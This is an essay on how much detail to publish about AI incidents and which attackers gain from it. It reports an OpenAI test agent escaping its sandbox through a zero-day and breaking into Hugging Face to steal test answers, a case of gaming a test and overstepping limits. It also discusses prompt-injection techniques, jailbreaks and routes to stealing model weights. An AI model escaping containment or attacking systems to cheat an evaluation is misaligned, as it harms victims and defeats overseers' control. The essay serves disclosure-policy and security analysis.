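# Which attackers learn from published AI incident details

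## What incident reports reveal and how an attacker could gain from them

An AI incident report describes a harmful or nearly harmful event involving an AI system, such as an attack on the company that built it, misuse by a user, or a test in which the system did something its developers had not intended. Companies write these reports for customers, regulators, other developers and the public, who want to know what happened and how to prevent it from happening again, but attackers can read published reports too. How much detail a company should publish depends on which attackers gain from it, what they gain, and how that compares with what everyone else learns.

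There is no settled definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses. Legal definitions are narrower. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can use to run it) meets that definition only if it results in death or bodily injury. Laws like this one require developers to report to authorities, and most of the technical detail that outsiders can read is what companies chose to publish.

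Companies differ widely in how much they disclose about incidents and to whom. In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Fortune (2026) reported a one-sentence comment from Anthropic, which said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web added that Anthropic had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Other notices are meant only for customers but may still become public. Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies, notified its customers of a breach on 9 November 2026, and Claims Journal published *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) the next day.

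Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went to the other extreme after an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, took a few pages to describe how the attacker got in, how the company noticed and what it had fixed. The attacker turned out to be an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. The agent had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. In late July, Hugging Face published a full forensic timeline. According to the timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent took about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that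 the timeline also serves as "a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches", and copied several pieces of the agent's code from it to his blog.

Documents like that timeline are still unusual. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed nine databases of AI incidents, with counts updated to June 2025, and found that only three describe incidents in enough detail to reproduce them. The largest database, the OECD's monitor, has more than 4,500 entries drawn from research papers and the media but is not one of the three. There is pressure for more detail, though. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what an adequate report on a compromised AI agent should contain. The resulting list includes the agent's message history, every change to its memory, the tools it used and the identity it used them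 under.

### Five things a reader can take away

An incident report can contain at least five kinds of detail that are useful to an attacker, and a company can publish some of them without the others. The Hugging Face case has an example of each.

At a minimum, an incident report reveals that an attack is possible. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes hazardous data, such as a bomb blueprint, from hazardous ideas, which can be enough for a capable developer who will work out the details. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites the case of al-Qaeda, which began a biological weapons programme after noticing how worried the United States was about bioterrorism. The opening paragraph of Hugging Face's notice revealed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out a break-in from start to finish. As Hugging Face pointed out, the security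 industry had been predicting AI-run intrusions for some time, so an attacker who read the notice mainly learned that the idea worked. Bostrom writes that merely demonstrating that something can be done sometimes makes it more likely that someone will repeat it. He also thinks that drawing attention to even a well-known idea makes it more dangerous, because an adversary has to choose among countless ways of doing harm.

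The agent supplied a dataset with instructions hidden in its configuration, and Hugging Face's own processing software carried them out. Hugging Face has closed that route, but other companies also process files that strangers upload, and the fix doesn't protect them. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it released the details "because the technique matters more than the incident". That gives attackers as good a reason as defenders to read the timeline.

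Knowledge of a specific flaw in a product loses value quickly, because it helps an attacker only while some customers have not installed the update that fixes it. OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment through a zero-day, a flaw that the maker did not know about and so had not fixed, in software that relayed downloads. OpenAI's first account described the escape but, as The Record noted, did not identify the software. The name came out within days anyway. Willison reported that it was Artifactory, made by JFrog, whose release notes for a new version credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws.

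Some evidence suggests that attackers make less use of published flaws than one might fear. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected firms early use of Mythos to find flaws in their software. The study starts from the premise that every disclosure useful to defenders also informs attackers. Yet the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, because the additional flaws found were latent ones that attackers had not been using. This is reassuring about flaws that defenders find first and have a chance to fix, but we can't infer much from it about techniques, which no single vendor can patch.

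A working artefact is something usable as it stands, such as exploit code. The fragments that Willison copied come close. One is the line that made Hugging Face's software run the agent's instructions, with a placeholder in place of the instructions. Another has a placeholder instead of a network address. The reader therefore learns how to run code on someone else's machine but still has to write that code, which is easy for a professional and hard for a beginner. The same distinction applies to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that releasing exact prompts or reusable templates may make misuse easier. It recommends publishing aggregate results and giving the affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the rest.

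Fifth, incident reports reveal what the defender can and cannot see. Hugging Face explained that an AI model sorting its security alerts had flagged the intrusion. Among its improvements, it said that a serious alert now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". A suspicious reader will infer that this was not the case before, and will notice that the agent had moved through the company's clusters over a weekend. The reader also learns that commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an intruder, so Hugging Face had to use a model it ran itself. The later timeline shows that the company deciphered most, but not all, of what the agent had encrypted.

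This can help an attacker, though none of it is itself an attack. According to Fortune, the group that got into Mythos located the model partly by guessing, based on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup. That knowledge was not published, but a thorough report contains the same kind of ordinary facts about how a company arranges its systems. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows what a reporting scheme records could design an attack that does not show up in it. They add that someone could attack a company solely to force it to file a report and so disclose something confidential. They propose separating the evidence that a company logs for investigators from the part of it that outsiders can read.

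### Who the attackers are

Attackers differ greatly in skill and number. In 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed how much AI would help attackers and divided them into three classes: highly capable states; a middle group of other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime; and less skilled attackers. A slightly simpler division is enough here.

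State services are the intelligence and military hackers of a small number of countries. They have salaried specialists, patience, and the means to do their own research. Criminal groups are far more numerous and mostly want money. Their skill varies widely, and many can follow a technical write-up that they could not have written. Individuals with little skill are by far the most numerous, and they mostly run tools that other people built. Some attackers, such as companies that sell spyware to governments, don't fit neatly into any of these classes, but the three differ enough to show why the same report can be worthless to one reader and valuable to another.

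Lewis and colleagues, writing about biology, argue that the risk of publishing easily discovered information depends on who the likely bad actors are. If they are few and highly sophisticated, the information can circulate widely, because they already have it or will soon find it, and everyone else benefits. If there are many unsophisticated ones, publishing it is risky, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own. AI companies face both groups at once.

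### The middle-skill zone

The most careful treatment of the problem is in a paper about AI research, not incidents. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. The paper examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe ended up more wary of openness in AI than in computer security, but their framework is useful even to readers who disagree with that conclusion. For attackers, the framework comes down to two questions.

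One factor is what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, meaning whether the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. An attacker might discover it independently, get it from another attacker, or read it in someone else's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe think the last route should not count, because if every author assumed that another would soon publish the same thing, they would all publish without weighing the harm. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt. The same point applies to incident reports. OpenAI withheld the name of a product, but another company's release notes soon revealed it.

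Publishing the details of an incident may teach attackers little, because, unlike with research, someone hostile has usually already carried out the attack and may have told others about it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Hugging Face incident, where the intruder was an AI agent in a test. As far as anyone knows, no criminal or spy had the details of that particular chain of steps until the timeline appeared.

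The other question is whether the attacker could absorb and apply the knowledge. That depends on whether he would come across the publication and understand it, and whether he would also need money, equipment and skills that it does not supply. Lewis and colleagues compare pieces of knowledge to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less dangerous when more of the others are missing, and the most dangerous piece is the one that is hardest to find. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defensive knowledge can be used to attack, as when the design of a detection system shows someone how to avoid detection. This concern applies to every remark in an incident report about which alert fired and when.

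Attackers of middling skill gain the most from published incident details, because they can use the information but couldn't have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", referred to here as the middle-skill zone. The weakest attackers gain little because they can't use what they read, and the strongest gain little because they already knew it or could have worked it out.

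The position of the hump depends on what was published, and Shevlane and Dafoe give two extreme cases. In the "Einstein" case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge, so the most capable attackers gain along with the middling ones and the curve never falls on the right. In the "script kiddie" case (hacker slang for a person who runs other people's tools without understanding them), the knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, as with ready-made exploit code, so the hump extends left to include beginners. Different parts of a single publication can also help different attackers. Code helps weaker actors most, since strong ones could rebuild it from the description, while a striking insight most helps strong actors who had not quite reached it themselves.

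Of the five things an incident report can reveal, a working artefact plainly helps script kiddies, and a technique helps attackers of middling skill. The defender's own view, such as how quickly a company's staff respond on a Sunday, can help attackers at every level, including state services, which one would expect to have the least to learn. An outsider cannot deduce this information, however skilled he is. He has to break in, bribe someone or read it in a report. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, independent discovery is close to impossible.

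### Counting the attackers helped

Shevlane and Dafoe offer no formula, but their two questions can be turned into one easily enough. For each class of attacker:

attackers helped = number in class × share who read × capacity to apply × (1 − already-known share)

Capacity to apply is the proportion of readers in the class who could turn the information into an attack. The already-known share is the proportion who would have had the information without publication. The table below illustrates how these quantities interact when a company publishes a technique. Every figure in it is invented, since nobody has measured them.

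| Class | Number | Share who read | Capacity to apply | Already-known share | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State services | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Criminal groups | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Individuals with little skill | 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 16 |

The 0.5 for intelligence services is an expected number, because each of the ten services has a 5 per cent chance of learning something new. The unweighted count is much higher for criminal groups, which fall in the middle-skill zone, than for the other attackers. The hundred thousand beginners yield only 16, because few of them read the report and hardly any of those who do can act on it.

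The multiplication assumes that whether a group already knows a technique is unrelated to whether it can use it, but the two are surely related. Of the 1,000 criminal groups, 300 read the report. Of those 300, 90 could apply the technique and 150 already knew it. Publication would help none of the 90 capable groups if they all already knew the technique, and all 90 if none of them did. The figure of 45 assumes no connection between knowledge and ability. Skilled groups are more likely to be well informed, so the true number is probably lower. The formula would be exact if it used the share who already knew the technique among readers able to use it, rather than among the whole class, but that share is even harder to find out.

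Counting attackers also gives a spy agency the same weight as an individual with little skill. Suppose instead that a state service, once helped, does 100 times as much harm as a criminal group, and that a low-skilled individual does a tenth as much as a criminal group. (These weights are also invented.) The results are then 50 for states (0.5 × 100), 45 for criminal groups (45 × 1) and 1.6 for individuals (16 × 0.1).

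The figure of 50 for states depends heavily on their already-known share. If that share is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the number of services helped falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the weighted figure falls from 50 to 10. States then account for less than a fifth of the total harm instead of just over half. Raising the share for criminal groups by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.54, would lower their figure only from 45 to 41.4. The two classes have equal figures when the share for states is 0.955. Nobody can estimate what foreign intelligence services know to the third decimal place, so anyone who claims that a publication mainly helps states, or that it hardly helps them at all, is relying on a guess about that number.

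The ranking changes again with the content. Let the company publish a working artefact alongside the technique, and suppose that half of the unskilled readers can now use it instead of one in a hundred. The number of individuals helped rises from 16 to 800 and the weighted figure from 1.6 to 80, more than either of the other classes had in the original example. (AI tools may raise capacity to apply in much the same way, though they may raise the already-known share as well, if *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is right that cheap searching lets attackers find flaws with or without disclosure.)

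Suppose instead that the company leaves out the code but describes its own blind spots. Skill can't replace inside information, so assume that only half of the state services would have known about these without the report. The report then helps the other five, for a total of 500 at the same weight of 100 each. That weight is too high here, because knowing where a company isn't looking doesn't give an attacker access. With a weight of 10, the total is 50, as much as states gained from the technique itself.

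## Three views on publishing incident details

Defenders read incident reports too, so counting the attackers a report helps answers only half of the question. People who have compared the effects on attackers and defenders fall roughly into three camps. Some would publish by default, some would withhold by default, and others would decide case by case how much to disclose and to whom. Few of them had AI incidents in mind. The best-known argument for withholding concerns AI research, and the most developed argument for deciding case by case concerns terrorism, so both need some adjustment before they apply to a company that has just lost data to an intruder.

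### Publish by default

Those who favour publishing usually argue first that attackers already know most of the details. Security firms test AI products by attacking them, often with prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to a model into text that it reads. Some of these testers post collections of attack prompts online. In November 2025, Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, argued that this endangers the testers' clients. Miessler (2025) gave a blunt reply the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, arguing that anyone who wants to attack at scale has long known how to build a program that combines and varies prompts automatically, and can now get an AI model to write one from a single request. In his view, publication teaches nothing new to "most attackers—especially the good ones".

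Miessler is offering an insider's judgement, not a measurement. He also had his own AI system research whether sharing attack methods helps attackers or defenders more, and reports that the results were mixed but leaned towards defenders. His remark about the good attackers is easy to believe, but his claim about most attackers has much less support.

Defenders know less than attackers about how AI models are misused. An attacker knows what he did, and the company that runs the model may find out, but a bank or a rival developer learns nothing unless that company discloses it. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* defends the threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on the grounds that nobody else can see how attackers use these models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted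 between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". It hopes the findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms and give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats.

Forrester views these reports favorably but says they are also marketing. Distrust holds back sales of AI to large companies, and a report in which the vendor detects an attacker, steps in and adds new safeguards helps build trust. The reports can still be accurate, but the marketing motive affects which incidents reach the public, since companies are probably keener to describe attacks they stopped than attacks they missed. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical.

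The third argument is that outsiders notice things the company missed. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written in the days after OpenAI admitted that its agent had attacked Hugging Face. They call outside experts "invaluable" in analysing the breach and see "a lot to be learned from the collective scrutiny of the outside world". The people they have in mind include academics, online sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

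By Arnold and Llerena's own account, though, these outsiders had by then contributed mostly good questions. They list several from the researcher Stephen Casper, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, and how much effort it took to stop them. A regulator could learn a great deal from honest answers to most of these, and they would be of little use to an attacker. Other questions on their list are more delicate, such as how OpenAI detected the breach and how long that took, because an intruder planning another breach would want the same information.

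Border control offers a stronger example of outside scrutiny. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes how two academics, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used performance figures on a government website to study the fingerprint system that screened visitors to the United States. They found that a terrorist could get past it by degrading his fingerprints, and that scanning more fingers whenever the prints were poor would counter this, even if the terrorist knew about the remedy. The programme's managers had never considered that anyone might cheat in this way, so they could hardly have sought the right experts in private.

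The victim of the July 2026 attack also favoured openness. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes a 21 July statement by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." He added that it would be solved in the open, "with broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His view carries some weight because his company had just been attacked. But the company's business is hosting openly available models, and his statement is at least as much about who should have access to AI as about how much of an attack to describe. OpenAI gave a narrower reason the same day, saying it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and to show what models could now do.

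### Withhold by default

Shevlane and Dafoe favor the opposite presumption for AI research. They tentatively argue that the security value of publishing it will be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. Two parts of their reasoning also apply to incidents.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply to the claim that dangerous attackers already know what publication would reveal. They grant that states running disinformation campaigns may well employ people who could do the research themselves, but they want the population of wrongdoers considered "in its totality, rather than cherry-picking the most capable actors". Their reply addresses the weakest point in Miessler's argument, because publication can still help the many attackers in the middle-skill zone even if it teaches the best ones nothing.

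The other concerns how quickly defenders can act on a warning. Disclosure works well for software flaws because the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper by Matt Blaze on buildings where one master key opens every door. Blaze showed how to work out the master key from an ordinary one, and conceded that the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locks, unlike software, can't be updated remotely. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility, though publishing was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

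Many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like those in the locks, are hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to abandon. A detector for synthetic speech might help, but running it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones. When a weakness lasts for years, a published account of how to exploit it remains useful to attackers for all that time, while defenders gain little after the first warning.

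Cox makes the same argument about prompt injection. In the passages Miessler quotes, she says that "these attacks are not patchable", and that hardening a model against even 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly infinite number of variations. Miessler answers that no security is absolute and that stopping 50 to 90 per cent of attacks still reduces risk significantly.

He is right that partial defences have value, but how much depends on how often the attacker can try. If a filter stops 90 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and would almost certainly succeed if the filter stopped only half. Cox has in mind an attacker like this, who takes a published prompt and keeps changing it. The filter works far better if the company also notices repeated failures and closes the account.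 Whether a weakness counts as unfixable therefore depends partly on the other defences around it.

Much of what goes wrong in an AI incident is easier to fix than this. The flaw in Hugging Face's processing software was an ordinary one, and the company fixed it, so Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning favours disclosing it. Their pessimism fits jailbreaks and impersonation better. They also consider only how openness affects security, and say that its other benefits, such as letting outsiders hold laboratories to account, may outweigh a loss of security.

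MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some of its advice sounds like support for withholding. Its first listed countermeasure is to "limit the public release of technical information about the AI stack" behind an organisation's products. The advice also covers physical locations, researchers' names and the structure of departments, from which an attacker might infer the rest. MITRE's reason is that attackers can search papers and company blogs to learn how a target uses AI, and blogs tend to contain more practical detail. However, MITRE grades searching blogs as "feasible", which is lower than the "realized" grade it gives to collecting publicly available models and datasets.

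MITRE's advice is about how a company describes its products, and doesn't imply that MITRE wants incidents kept quiet. MITRE runs a scheme for sharing AI incidents, and one of its vice-presidents described the scheme's purpose as "standardized and rapid information sharing". The advice still matters to anyone drafting an incident report, because a report can give away the same details as a product description.

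Publishers can withhold dangerous details voluntarily, without a law or a censor. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an essay in the journal Homeland Security Affairs, asks for self-restraint from people who publish assessments of weak infrastructure or think up creative attacks. It argues that people have resisted handling dangerous facts more carefully partly because they imagine draconian limits on speech. For AI companies, self-restraint would mean having an editor check whether any defender needs each paragraph of an incident report.

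### Decide each time what to tell and whom

Computer security already has a routine for this, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker gets some time to prepare a fix, and the details come out afterwards. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* applies this routine to flaws it finds in other people's software. The company prefers to report them to the maker's security address, through a private channel on the code-hosting site GitHub, or to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which coordinates the handling of such flaws. By default it avoids public bug trackers.

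The routine assumes that somebody owns the flaw and can fix it. A technique has no owner, so a company that wants to warn people about one has to choose whom to tell in some other way. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* urges defenders to share intelligence through CERTs and the bodies that coordinate security within an industry, because attackers already share tools and "operate as syndicates". In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks on clients, predicts that the most advanced work will move into invitation-only groups, where AI companies can't collect it to train their models. He has long thought that sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm, and he admits that the change will make it harder for newcomers to learn and will force security teams that built their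 detection on public research to invest in private partnerships.

There is no equivalent routine for an AI system that misbehaves by itself. In September 2026, after further reports of its agents misbehaving online, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns* reported. According to Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the company has since published a framework and six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models.

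Shapiro and Siegel give the fullest account of how to decide whether to publish. They ask when a government should release information that terrorists could use, and they distinguish information about the terrorists themselves from general and target-specific information. General information, such as data on telecommunications networks, can help either side discover weaknesses neither yet knows about. Target-specific information reveals a weakness the government has already found. An AI company's description of a technique resembles general information, while its description of its own slow response on weekends is target-specific.

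For general information, Shapiro and Siegel imagine a race in which the government looks for weaknesses to repair and terrorists look for weaknesses to attack. Any release speeds up both searches. The longer the terrorists search for a better target, the more targets the government repairs. If society finds and repairs weaknesses much faster than the terrorists find them, release helps, and it may make further searching so unrewarding that the terrorists settle for a poorer target. If the terrorists are much better at searching, any release is harmful. Shapiro and Siegel consider this case highly unlikely, because a small underground group has almost no capacity for research while a whole society has a great deal.

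That assumption is much less safe for AI incidents. Intelligence services have research staff, and criminals can use AI models to do their reading and searching. Defenders can use the same models, but after finding a weakness they also have to repair it across thousands of organisations.

For a weakness that the government already knows about, the choice comes down to two chances: that the attacker knows of it, and that an attack on it succeeds. Publication raises the first and, if defenders make use of it, lowers the second. Shapiro and Siegel work this out in a formal model, but a simplified version shows the logic. Let *k* be the chance that the attacker knows already, which plays the same part as the already-known share. Let *s* be his chance of success while the details stay private and *s′* his chance once they are public. Assume that he attacks whenever he knows, and that publication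 makes certain he knows. The risk is then *k* × *s* without publication and *s′* with it, so publication lowers the risk when

*k* > *s′* / *s*

If publication lets defenders halve the attacker's chance of success, it helps only when *k*, the probability that he already knew, is above 0.5. If they can cut his chance by only a tenth, *k* has to exceed 0.9. This is another form of Shevlane and Dafoe's point about weaknesses that are hard to fix, that when defenders can do little, publication makes sense only if nearly every attacker already knows.

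As a rough test for *k*, Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether a casual observer could spot the weakness. Anyone can see tank cars full of dangerous chemicals pass a few blocks from the US Capitol, so publishing that fact tells attackers little. If airport swabs routinely missed a certain explosive, a terrorist would need to do real research to find out, so the government should not disclose it. They also warn that strengthening one site may send attackers to another that matters more. Similarly, if only large AI companies have the staff to act on a report, publishing it could push attackers towards smaller companies.

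Private notification is appealing because it lowers *s* without raising *k* by much. Shapiro and Siegel think it works tolerably well for known weaknesses, where the government can contact the owner directly. They are doubtful about using it for general information. Officials would have to know who the right experts are and what those experts need, and the fingerprint case shows how easily officials can fail to know either.

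An owner who has been warned may still do nothing. Publicity can embarrass the owner into spending money, which a confidential letter cannot do. After the attacks of September 2001, the American nuclear regulator revised its list of the threats that power plants must be able to repel. It left out some weapons that intelligence assessments had considered a real danger, because the industry thought them "prohibitively expensive to defend against". Electricity companies began to take spare transformers seriously only after many articles were published about how few they had.

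Researchers can combine the two by warning those who can fix a weakness before publishing it. Wein and another colleague, Yifan Liu, worked out how a terrorist could poison the milk supply, and told government and industry months before they published. Health officials still tried to block the paper. Shapiro and Siegel remark that the objection makes sense only if the officials knew the dairies had not fixed the problem.

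The people who decide what to release may also have their own reasons for secrecy. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 67 per cent said secrecy had increased since 2000. Sixty per cent thought the changes in how the government controlled information had made society no safer or less safe. When deciding what to release, 40 per cent gave "a lot" of weight to political backlash. These are opinions, not measurements of safety, but the last figure should worry anyone who would let the organisation that had the incident decide what to publish. A company that fears lawsuits can say it is withholding details for security when it is mainly protecting itself. Publishing can also be self-interested, since a company may do it mainly to advertise.

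### Disagreements that are only apparent

Some of these people would agree if they discussed the same paragraph of a report. Cox's most serious accusation is that testers publish what they used against their own clients. Miessler replies that he and his colleagues are very careful not to publish prompts that worked on a customer, and that they share only the technique or the category. Both therefore favour withholding working artefacts aimed at a particular company. They disagree about generic collections and about whether other testers are as careful.

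The same holds for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe, though cautious about AI research, find a reasonable case for publishing flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Coordinated disclosure prescribes this too, and few who favour openness ask for more. Anthropic publishes case studies but shares some intelligence only with authorities and industry partners. Arnold and Llerena, who want far more reporting, accept that hazardous information is a real concern and ask for clear rules on confidentiality. Much of the reporting they want would go to officials rather than the public, as reports under the European code for AI developers already do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

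Hardly anyone wants to publish a working exploit for an unpatched vulnerability or to hide that a serious incident took place. People disagree about the details in between, especially techniques that no single company can fix and what a defender failed to see.

### The questions in dispute

The remaining disagreement is about facts, and five of them matter most.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether state services already know what is published depends on the content, because very few groups outside the research community could have come up with the original insight in a paper. An incident report seldom contains a comparable insight, though it may reveal a company's blind spots.

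**Do criminals read reports and copy them?** Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, appeared to collect bug bounty submissions while preparing attacks on particular targets. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so this suggests that some criminals study security reports, though not that they study accounts of AI incidents. It is harder to establish that attackers copy what they read. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state group had used AI to run attacks with little human involvement, and by September 2026 it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. Some of them may have read the description, but Anthropic also points to free software that does much the same job. An attacker who copied a report looks the same as one who downloaded a tool or came up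 with the idea independently.

**Can novices apply what they read?** Fussell recalls that six years ago, beginners who read about a technique had to set up a laboratory, work through failures and build skill before they could use it, which gave defenders time. If that delay persists, a company can describe a technique fairly freely as long as it leaves out the code.

Fussell thinks AI tools are closing the gap between knowing a technique and carrying it out, and concludes that professionals should publish less. Miessler thinks the same tools make publication less helpful to attackers, who can now work things out without it. Both effects could be real and cancel out. Suppose AI raises the share of readers who can apply a technique from 10 to 40 per cent, and the share who already know it from 20 to 80 per cent. Publication helps readers who can apply the technique but don't already know it,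 and they make up 8 per cent of readers both before and after (0.1 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 0.2). The disagreement is about which share rises faster, and neither writer gives a figure for either.

**Do defenders act on what they learn?** Forrester wants companies to use the AI developers' reports but complains that too many pay them little attention. If that is true of most readers, *s′* is hardly lower than *s*, and publication reduces the risk only when attackers were almost certain to know already. A company could then still justify publishing on grounds of accountability, but could no longer claim that it makes anyone safer.

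## State intelligence services and the theft of model weights

Intelligence services seem to have the least to learn from a published incident, and model weights are among the things they would most like to steal. A thief who copies the weights saves the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass on the unrestricted version. If the services already know every method of theft, a company could publish a full account of one without considering what they might learn from it.

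That claim is hard to test directly because almost no thefts are publicly known. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Two well-known models did leak, but through people who already had access. Sella Nevo, who led research on the subject at RAND, an American research institute, described both cases in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In 2023 Meta was giving its Llama model to almost anyone who asked, and someone put it online. A year later an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model called Miqu. Evidence on what states learn therefore has to come from how they use other kinds of published security information.

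### RAND's catalogue of attack routes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the standard work on how someone might steal weights, lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Many are common in everyday crime, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or attacking software that nobody has updated. Others require the resources of a state, such as working out what a computer is doing from the electricity it uses, getting a recruit hired by the company, or taking over the building by military force.

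Nevo and colleagues searched for evidence that someone had used each route successfully against a real system. Where they found none, they kept the route if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret. They concluded that attackers had already used the "vast majority" of the 38 routes in the real world, and gave hundreds of examples from attacks on computer systems of every kind. These examples show that the methods work, but don't show that anyone has used them to steal a model.

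RAND defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) to judge who could use each route. Each level describes the most resources a single operation can draw on.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
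| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, including spies as well as hackers | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state services |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

According to Nevo, most countries can't do better than OC4. The leading ones can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. States therefore differ in skill, and even a very capable service will attack most of its targets with less than its best.

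Experts then scored how feasible each route was at each level, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. By their scores, eight routes were infeasible for anyone below OC4 but feasible for states (about a dozen, according to the summary). The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, so the scores for states are the least reliable. Nevo recalled that some experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable state, while others thought that nothing physically possible would. He considers the first view clearly wrong and the second somewhat overstated.

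The scale is also dated. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described a politically motivated hacker and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims. It said that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If AI can do most of a team's work, RAND's headcounts are too high.

Nevo and colleagues published the catalogue because they thought defenders lacked a shared understanding of the threat. AI companies had been planning their security internally. The researchers accept that companies can't responsibly reveal everything, but they argue that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its company. Governments also need to know what a given set of precautions would stop so that they can judge a company's promise to protect its models. RAND found that even some senior security experts had not heard of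 certain offensive tools or presumed them infeasible, especially those that rich states use. One of its examples is a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

There is a good case for publishing a catalogue of methods attackers have already used, because a company that had never considered the exotic ones learns a lot from it, while the services that invented them learn nothing. The case for publishing the scores is weaker, since a less experienced service could use them to see which routes experts think are within its reach.

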